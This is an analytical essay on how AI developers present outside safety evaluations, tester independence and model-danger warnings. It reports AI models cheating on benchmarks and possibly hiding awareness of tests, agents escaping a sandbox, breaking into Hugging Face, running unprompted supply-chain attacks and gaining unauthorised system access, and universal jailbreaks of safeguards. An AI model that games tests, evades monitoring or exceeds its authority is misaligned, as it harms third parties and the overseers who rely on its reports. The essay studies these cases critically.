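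UK AISI often tests models with some safeguards switched off to find out what the underlying model can do. After AI agents went beyond the limits of one of its cyber tests in July 2026, the institute stressed that the configurations it had tested were not commercially available, SecurityBrief UK reported. A developer can fairly make the same point when such a test goes badly, but it should then not use a good result from that set-up to advertise the product.

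### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measurement is the 50% time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long skilled people take. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 software tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then fitted a curve of success against task length and looked for the length at which the curve crossed 50%.

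Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
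|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

An invented example shows how changing the scoring rule can have such a large effect. Suppose a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 45% of 16-hour tasks. If its success rate follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve on a logarithmic scale of task length, it falls to 50% at about 13 hours. If the testers instead count some cheating as success, and this raises the 16-hour figure to 75%, the curve crosses 50% at 256 hours. That is 16 times the length of the longest task tested, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

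METR said it did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly better than other leading models at software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, Sol's developer, had shared.

METR also found the cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected bad behaviour in internal use and told METR about it, which suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR added that it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade monitoring. Apollo's results raise a similar problem. According to OpenAI's system card, Sol said it thought it was in an alignment test in 16% of Apollo's samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may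 have recognised fewer tests, or it may have mentioned its suspicions less often.

The outside testers disagreed on whether cheating had increased. UK AISI found that Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples in its cyber tests, slightly below GPT-5.5's 15%. METR had cautioned that the rate can depend on the instructions and task wording, so both findings may be right. OpenAI included both findings in its card.

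### What OpenAI and the press repeated

In the system card's summary, OpenAI reported the high rate of cheating and METR's view that the result was not robust, but none of METR's three figures. This was more accurate than quoting 11.3 hours alone would have been. OpenAI also said the cheating might reflect better instruction following and training meant to make the model more persistent.

Neither of the announcements that most customers would read, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (26 June 2026) and *GPT‑5.6* (9 July 2026, for the general release), mentions METR or its result. The July post refers to testing with "external experts" without naming them, but it does name Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, and describes its coding index as independent. The post also quotes a customer, the president of the coding company Cursor, praising GPT‑5.6 for its persistence, the quality that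 OpenAI's card had linked to the cheating.

OpenAI treated the outside tests of its safeguards in much the same way. It gave UK AISI access to its safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policies, which real attackers wouldn't have. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it was shown, but UK AISI expected to find more. The system card includes all of this. In the July post, OpenAI called the safeguards its "most robust" to date and acknowledged that people would discover new jailbreaks. Both statements may be true, but the post did not mention that government testers had broken the safeguards in every round.

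The press reported METR's numbers with surprising care. Transformer gave 11.3 hours and over 270 hours, with METR's warning that neither was robust. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gave the same range. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, also included the 71-hour estimate and its very wide interval. eWeek put the score's dependence on scoring rules in its headline, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). These reports left out the 71-hour figure most often, but none presented a single number as the model's score.

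METR's earlier results had been reported with less of their uncertainty. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, and contributed much to the impression that progress was accelerating. But the interval around it ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. David Rein of METR told readers that the organisation meant it when it called the measurement "extremely noisy". By November, METR had put the difficulty of measurement in the title of its own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

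Test results are also used to rank models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of UK AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, ahead of Claude Mythos Preview at 68.6%. UK AISI's April report had given Mythos Preview 73% on expert-level challenges. Mythos Preview's two scores differ by more than the gap between the two models, possibly because the institute changed the set of tasks in between, so these numbers don't establish that GPT-5.5 was better at hacking.

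A company can also pick a flattering comparison out of an incident. In the July test, UK AISI identified 19 events in which agents crossed the intended limits. OpenAI noted that two of them involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved "models from another lab". Without knowing how many times the institute ran each model, readers can't tell from these counts whose models were more likely to misbehave. AISI emphasised the behaviour itself, which it described as "possible, sustained, and new".

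### Results that developers would not have chosen

Outsiders do publish findings that embarrass the companies they work with. In May 2026, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR says Anthropic helped by answering more than two dozen questions and sharing a draft of an internal review.

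UK AISI's report of 28 September 2026 was more damaging for a product. It described GPT-6 Astra carrying out supply-chain attacks in simulations without being asked to. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) gives the rate as 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of Astra and switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Customers therefore can't tell from these rates how often the released product would do this. The rates are better evidence that Astra was more inclined than Sol to exceed its authority in that situation.

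Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* also describes a different test, a simulation of 54,218 tasks, in which Astra did better than Sol. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. A model can show fewer problems than another across a broad sample of tasks but more in a test built around one opportunity to misbehave. OpenAI could truthfully advertise the broad result, but the targeted one would be more useful to a customer whose agents install or publish software.

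In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated during the attack, and published its findings on 26 August.

OpenAI had some influence over how the public learned about the incident. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI had changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on it and removed non-public data. The researchers said the main conclusions had not changed. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published on the incident the same day, and the article does not make clear whose report it means. Even if the conclusions stayed the same, the changes matter because tone and emphasis often shape how readers and reporters summarise a report.

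In another report, on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This is worrying for anyone who thinks safety work is already behind, but it may appeal to investors, since Anthropic was preparing to go public.

Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful, and METR acknowledged that the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". He also wrote, "We redacted a lot", and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive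 and could help other developers go faster. The second reason is a real safety concern, but outsiders can't judge how many of the redactions it justifies.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's publicly available models. Each gave the other access with some external safeguards relaxed, so that filters would not interfere with the tests. Both published their findings that August.

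Anthropic reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was at least as well aligned overall as its own models. Anthropic was more critical of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which cooperated more readily with simulated misuse. It found some sycophancy in every model it studied from either company except o3.

OpenAI reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user's conflicted with them. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, which kept their errors low but limited their usefulness. They also resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

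Each company therefore published something good about a competitor, which is more credible than praise for its own products. The criticism is harder to weigh because each had developed its tests while working on its own models, so it may have known much better how to make those models behave well. OpenAI said it was not aiming for exact like-for-like comparisons. Each company also knew that the other was about to publish, which probably discouraged both exaggeration and harshness. The exercise did not become routine straight away, but by September 2026 the two companies had neared a deal to test each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*.

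### The comparison with credit ratings

Critics of these arrangements sometimes compare AI testers to credit rating agencies such as Moody's, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Since the 1970s, the borrowers have usually paid for the grades. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave their top grade, triple-A, to large numbers of securities built from risky mortgages. The American commission that investigated the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

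Fees are only part of the problem. In 2009 the economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed that ratings can become inflated even if every agency is honest. Honest agencies will rate a complicated product differently, and a seller who sees several ratings can publish the most favourable one. This part of the comparison holds for AI, because the models are complicated, testers disagree (as METR and UK AISI did about Sol's cheating), and the developer chooses whom to invite and whom to quote.

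The comparison fits commercial testing firms best. OpenAI had four private organisations attack GPT-5.6's safeguards, giving them access from 3 June 2026, and wrote that it had long-standing relationships with firms that had worked on many of its launches. It presented this as an advantage because these testers already know its systems. That is probably true, but a firm that expects to work on the next launch also has a reason to keep its client happy.

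Credit rating agencies are an imperfect comparison for METR and UK AISI. METR refuses payment from developers for this work, and British taxpayers fund UK AISI. Neither gives an overall grade that a company could print on a product, and UK AISI says its tests are not safety certificates. Rating agencies also had more influence, because many financial regulations and investment funds required a good rating. No comparable rule requires customers to buy only models that METR has approved.

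In other respects AI testing is weaker than credit rating. Investors can eventually check an agency's ratings against defaults on thousands of bonds. AI testers have no such record for catastrophic risks, so a tester may be too lenient for years without anyone noticing. An agency can also downgrade a borrower without the borrower's permission, whereas OpenAI had the right to stop METR from publishing conclusions based on non-public information.

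When Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal systems, it compared them to the government examiners who work permanently inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But a regulator appoints bank examiners, while Anthropic chose METR itself. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objected that six people cannot audit a leading AI company and that large banks get whole teams.

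The best evidence that it matters who appoints and pays testers comes from an experiment on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed all three conditions together, it can't show how much of the improvement came from taking away the factory's choice of auditor. That effect matters most for METR, which takes no fee from developers but still needs their invitation.

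## When a company announces that its own model is dangerous

When a developer voluntarily warns the public about its own model, the warning can be better publicity than praise. A report of faulty brakes gives car buyers a reason to stay away, but a report that an AI model is skilled at breaking into computers also gives customers a reason to buy it. A bank, for example, can use that skill to find its own weak points before a criminal does. In a briefing on one such announcement, *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS granted that the claims would get customers excited, but thought it naïve and dangerous to dismiss the warning.

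An early example is the system card for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. In one test, the model got a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA and claimed to have poor eyesight. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026), OpenAI told this story without mentioning how testers had prompted the model and intervened, and writers such as the historian Yuval Noah Harari repeated it. The article suggests that companies make their products sound scarier than they are because no other advertising works as well. The omission made GPT-4 look more independent than it had been, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI had this motive.

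### What a warning has to cost

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence asked how employers can tell capable applicants from the rest when everyone claims to be capable. Suppose employers pay 2 to workers they think capable and 1 to the others. A year of study costs a capable worker 0.5 in money and effort, and a less capable worker 1. If employers pay 2 only to people with a year and a half of study, studying leaves a capable worker with 1.25 and a less capable worker with 0.5. Either would get 1 without studying, so only the capable workers study. The diploma is therefore good evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing.

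Economists call an action like this a costly signal. It persuades because it would be too costly for someone whose claim was false. A high cost alone is not enough, since it must be harder to bear for someone who is bluffing than for someone telling the truth.

A company that withholds its best model as too dangerous to sell loses sales, and it loses more if the model is exceptional than if it is ordinary. Spence's argument requires the opposite: the signal must cost the honest company less. Withholding can still be credible if the honest company also avoids something by not selling, such as lawsuits, new regulation, or harm that its staff would regret. In an invented example, the publicity from withholding a model is worth 4 to either company, and selected partners would pay 2 for private access.

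| | Sell to everyone now | Withhold completely | Withhold, but sell to partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with a dangerous model | 10 in sales, less 8 in expected harm = 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Company with an ordinary model | 5 in sales = 5 | 4 | 6 |

If a company that withholds its model can't sell it to anyone, only a company with a dangerous model will withhold it, so the public can believe the warning. If the company can still sell the model to partners, withholding is the better choice whether the model is dangerous or ordinary, and the public learns nothing from the decision.

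The example leaves out what the partners learn. A partner that uses the model every day will notice if the model is ordinary, and may stop paying or complain. Restricted access can make a warning more believable if the partners are numerous, skilled and free to talk, even though the warning then costs the company less.

### GPT-2

OpenAI set the precedent in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent paragraphs. The company released a small version and held back the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

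OpenAI had no commercial model to sell in 2019, so this delay cost it almost no revenue, which makes it a weak signal. OpenAI was also about to start raising money from investors and could benefit from the attention. The delay did not prevent others from getting the technology for long. In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full-sized model, which had taken about $50,000 of cloud computing to train. Anyone could have used the copy, but little misuse followed. This suggests that OpenAI had overestimated the danger, and is poor evidence that its caution had worked.

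### Claude Mythos Preview, April to June 2026

Anthropic made its Mythos model available to its own staff on 24 February 2026. The public learned of it in March, before Anthropic had planned to announce it, when Fortune broke the story after a data leak (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026). Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that a misconfigured publishing system had exposed a draft blog post in which Anthropic warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit software flaws far faster than defenders could respond.

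Anthropic officially announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026), saying that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it would give access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They would use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

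Anthropic's central claim was that the model had found thousands of serious zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three that the makers had already repaired:

- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it
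- a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without noticing the problem
- several flaws in the Linux kernel that the model linked together to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine

The same day, Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages, its first for a model it was not putting on general sale. Anthropic concluded in the card that catastrophic risks remained low, although the press often summed up the decision to withhold the model as "too dangerous to release". It stated in a footnote that its safety policy had not required the decision, which was therefore voluntary, and so no written rule determined when the restriction would end.

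In one test described in the card, a simulated user told an early version of the model to escape from a sandbox, a sealed-off computer for testing, and message the researcher in charge. The model broke out to the open internet, and the researcher got its email while eating a sandwich in a park. Without being asked, the model also posted details of its exploit on obscure public websites. Anthropic's account includes the instruction that started the episode, unlike OpenAI's account of the TaskRabbit test. Anthropic also reported failures that would not help sell the model. When asked to stop one researcher's test run, an early version shut down everyone else's similar runs, despite warnings to be careful.

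Officials reacted quickly. The lawyer Katherine Forrest (2026) reports in *A Model Too Powerful to Release* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell held an emergency meeting with the leaders of major banks, including Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. There was also a separate call with technology leaders. In the New York Times, the columnist Thomas Friedman called Anthropic's decision a "terrifying warning sign". We can learn from these reactions how seriously people took the news, but little about the model.

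Two weeks after the announcement, Anthropic executive Guillaume Princen told AFP that the company wanted to "lay the risks out on the table" (TechCentral.ie, 2026). On 28 May, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had made "swift progress" on safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to the vetted partners on 9 June, 63 days after the announcement. Fable 5 had safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fortune noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a share offering just over a week earlier.

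The safeguards annoyed some customers. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic had made Fable 5 perform worse on some machine learning research without telling users. After an outcry, it changed the limit so that the model refuses such a request or passes it to a weaker model, and tells the user either way. By October, Anthropic had also made restricted access a standing programme with three tiers, through which qualifying security professionals can apply for models with fewer blocks.

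### The case that it was hype

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made the most specific objections. She told the Observer that Anthropic had given no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing security tools, and told NBC News that it had left out details others would need to verify its claims. In the Guardian's article on Anthropic's "bid to win the AI publicity war", she said the restricted release kept independent experts from checking the model, and called the announcement a way to show that Anthropic was "open for business".

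False positives matter because most code has no serious flaw. Suppose a program has a million functions and 100 of them contain serious flaws. One scanner finds 90 of the flaws but wrongly flags 1% of the sound functions, so it produces about 10,000 false alarms and fewer than one in a hundred of its reports is real. Another scanner also finds 90 flaws but wrongly flags only 0.01% of the sound functions, so nearly half of its reports are real. The companies selling them could both truthfully advertise 90 flaws. Readers likewise can't tell from "thousands of vulnerabilities" how many reports people had to check and throw away.

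Anthropic partly addressed the problem of verification. For many unrepaired flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full description. When it later reveals the description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic had the description in April. The hashes don't show how serious the flaws are or whether any are false alarms.

In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus argued that the demonstration was easier than a real attack, that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors. His first reason concerns a test in which the model had to turn known Firefox crashes into working exploits. Anthropic had removed the browser's sandbox, which normally contains an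 intruder who gets past the first defence.

Marcus was right about this, and Anthropic had disclosed it in the card. Anthropic also reported that almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had already fixed. The objection doesn't apply to the Linux example, in which the model took full control of the machine.

The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that Mythos's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities was not new. He noted that Anthropic had already reported that Opus 4.6 found over 500 zero-day vulnerabilities, and he cited a 2024 University of Illinois study in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of the vulnerabilities it was given. That study used only 15 known vulnerabilities, and GPT-4's success rate fell to 7% when it did not get their published descriptions, so it is weak evidence that older models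 could do what Mythos did.

Newport also considered the model's 83.1% on CyberGym, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6, to be solid incremental progress. CyberGym asks a model to reproduce known flaws in open-source software from a general description. The gain was about 16 points, but the model failed about half as often, and the test's 100% ceiling rules out a much larger gain. On Anthropic's own index, which combines many benchmarks, the recent rate of improvement was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where the recent period begins. The model's score on the index is also uncertain, because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure it precisely.

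Newport and Marcus both relied on an experiment by the security company Aisle, which gave small, cheap models the code behind flaws that Anthropic had publicised. The models recovered much of the same analysis. A commenter on Newport's essay pointed out that it counted this experiment twice, once through a post by the head of Hugging Face. The commenter also quoted Aisle's own caution that it had handed the models the faulty function directly, often with hints. Finding that function among millions of lines is most of the work. Aisle's answer is that cheap models could scan everything, but that would produce many false alarms unless the models rarely flagged sound code. Aisle's argument therefore depends on the false-positive rate, the same figure Khlaaf wanted from Anthropic.

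After the June release, Marcus returned to the subject in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*. He noted that some of the people behind OpenAI's 2019 post on GPT-2, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic, and he described their method as "scare, hype, release".

The dates fit the pattern, but Anthropic had written in April that its eventual goal was to let customers use models of this class safely, and that it would test new safeguards first. A June release with safeguards is consistent with that plan. The plan is easier to criticise for being vague, since Anthropic set no pass mark for the safeguards and did not say how much repair work partners had to finish first.

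### The case for Anthropic

The strongest evidence for Anthropic's claims is that other people fixed the flaws, which they had no reason to do unless the flaws were real. Mozilla reported in April that a new version of Firefox fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with help from an early version of Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 had led to 22 such fixes earlier in the year. Some of that difference may reflect a longer or more expensive search.

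The argument from lost revenue is weaker than it looks. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times what Anthropic charged for Opus 4.6. The $100 million in credits is measured at those prices, so providing them cost Anthropic less. Anthropic was also short of computing capacity. In May, the French technology site Clubic reported Amodei as saying that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of about 80 times in the first quarter, while the company had planned for 10 times a year. A company that can't serve all its customers gives up little revenue by keeping an expensive model off general sale for nine weeks.

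Lost sales therefore do little to make the warning credible. The partners' involvement does more, because Google, a direct competitor, and Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models, both had access to the model and good reason to point out an empty claim. Neither was neutral, since both had joined the announcement, but bluffing in front of them would still have been risky for Anthropic.

Restricted access also gave defenders some time. Attackers with the same model could search the same code, so even a head start of a few weeks helps the people who maintain that code. Consistent with this purpose, Anthropic monitored partners' use of the model but did not block any requests, because legitimate security work often looks like an attack.

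Anthropic could have launched more quietly by letting its partners publish their repairs and UK AISI publish its evaluation, without a website, partner logos or a project named after a butterfly. But it could hardly have stayed silent after the March leak, and bank regulators might not have reacted to a few software updates. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus himself credited Anthropic with "admirable restraint" in not releasing the model. He also passed on a friend's view that nobody can separate real concern from marketing without government oversight.

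### What the independent tests found

Two government bodies have since tested the model. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. This is evidence against the claim that it was only a slightly better Opus 4.6, although the simulated network had no defenders. According to Anthropic, other outside testers reported that the model failed to complete a simulation of an industrial control environment and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

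In July, CAISI included Mythos Preview in its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. The results set it beside two American models that anyone could buy:

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 57.2% ± 1.1 | 40.7% ± 1.1 | 38.1% ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive (285 hacking challenges) | 65.6% ± 2.8 | 70.5% ± 2.7 | 48.4% ± 3.0 |
| PortBench (translating software) | 80.1% ± 2.5 | 78.0% ± 2.6 | 60.7% ± 4.0 |

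ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives a vulnerable version and the patch that fixes it, then builds the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the share of 16 possible levels of control that it reaches across all the flaws. Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 16.5 points, more than ten times the standard error of the difference, so chance cannot explain the gap. On CTF-Archive, GPT-5.5 led by 4.9 points, only a little more than one standard error, so the two models were about level. They were also level on PortBench.

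These results partly support each side. Mythos Preview was well ahead of every other model in the table at building exploits, and its score was more than double GLM-5.2's 21.4%, which undercuts Marcus's suggestion that open-weight models were close. By July, a model that OpenAI was selling to the public had caught up at solving hacking challenges, so Anthropic was right that such abilities would soon spread, and its own restriction could delay that only briefly. CAISI switched off the American models' filters for these tests, so the scores measure what the models could do, and customers would have got less help.

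None of these benchmarks tests Anthropic's central claim, that the model can find unknown flaws in real software. ExploitBench and CyberGym start from known flaws, and hacking challenges contain flaws that someone planted. Only the repairs by outside maintainers are direct evidence about that claim, and a full assessment would also need the number of false alarms that came with them.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

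On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest capability threshold in its safety policy. Under that policy, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get access to the model's full abilities.

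The designation came with some delays for OpenAI. Reuters, in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), reported that in August OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Outsiders can't estimate how much these delays cost the company. OpenAI may also have paused because its own agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, regardless of Astra's test results.

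OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, two days after designating it Critical. It described the model as state of the art in cybersecurity, but the version on general sale refused advanced hacking requests. The company planned to offer security teams less restrictive safeguards through its Daybreak programme. Customers could therefore read the designation as a description of a premium product.

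The other decision concerned the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. At the end of September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that OpenAI had dropped plans to release it publicly in October. In internal alignment evaluations, the model had not reliably kept to what its user permitted. Unlike skill at finding software flaws, this behaviour is not something buyers want in an agent.

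The two announcements provide different evidence about motive. A company would want to call Astra Critical if it were promoting the model, and would have to if it were honestly following its own safety policy, so the designation is almost no evidence of which it was doing. The designation may well be accurate, as UK AISI's measurements of Mythos Preview's hacking ability were, but only tests of the model can settle that.

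Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain as promotion. Suppose a safety-minded company would shelve such a model 60% of the time and a company concerned only with publicity would do so 10% of the time. Someone who initially thought the two kinds of company equally likely should then be 86% confident that the company is safety-minded. But a company that cared only about profit might also shelve the model to avoid lawsuits, because an agent that exceeds its authority can delete a customer's files or attack someone else's systems. If such a company would do so 40% of the time, the same person should be only 60% confident.

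The decision is also weak evidence about OpenAI's earlier warnings, since a company can be careful about releasing an unreliable agent and still benefit from publicity about a capable one. Outsiders can't tell how much worse GPT-6.1 Astra was than the model already on sale, because the reports gave no scores. Poor alignment results did not stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in July, although METR had found that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. GPT-6.1 Astra may have behaved worse than Sol, or OpenAI may have become stricter after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

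## How test results are used with investors and customers

Publicity about a model's dangers also reaches people who are deciding whether to buy the developer's shares or products. The fullest account written for investors is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. An American company must publish such a document, describing its business and the risks to investors, before its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share. Trading opened on 19 November at $111.50, which valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion.

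### Safety as a reason to buy the shares

Anthropic links its legal structure to AI safety on the cover of the filing. The company is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose of developing AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board.

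Anthropic's founders also made safety part of their pitch. In a letter to prospective shareholders, quoted in Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, they said they started the company in large part to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic also told investors it has strict guardrails and trusted access programmes to block misuse, and that its approach differs from a typical company's. "Strict" is hard for an investor to interpret, because UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tried by late 2025, so even a strict guardrail may not stop an expert.

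Investors can check the governance claims more easily because the filing sets out who has which votes. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that the seven co-founders jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he thinks looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. The structure therefore protects Anthropic's safety policy from outside shareholders, but mostly while the founders want to keep it.

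Financial analysts use test results more directly, though they tend to cite capability scores. A research note by PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, gave Anthropic 9.0 for the durability of its competitive advantage. It cited Claude Opus 4.8's score of 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, compared with 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A lead in coding probably predicts sales, but it may not last. Mowshowitz wrote in October that Anthropic's models had since gone through a rough patch in practical quality compared with rivals' models.

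### What Anthropic concedes about its tests

The risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Several of them are about whether Anthropic can test its models well enough:

- It may develop models so quickly that it cannot adequately evaluate, safeguard or align them, as Mint reports.
- Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure alignment "may decline". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes this passage.
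- It may not discover some abilities until customers are already using a model, and might then have to withdraw or retrain it at significant expense, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026).

These warnings also apply to Anthropic's advertising. A year earlier, the company had called Opus 4.5 probably the best-aligned leading model, based partly on conversations that other models had graded. If newer models hide their objectives better, the same score on the same test is weaker evidence of good alignment. An investor who takes the risk factor seriously should give less weight to later alignment claims in launch posts.

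Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity evaluations (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). One model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. That is reassuring about the models' motives, but it also suggests that a model doing what testers asked could still break into someone else's computers.

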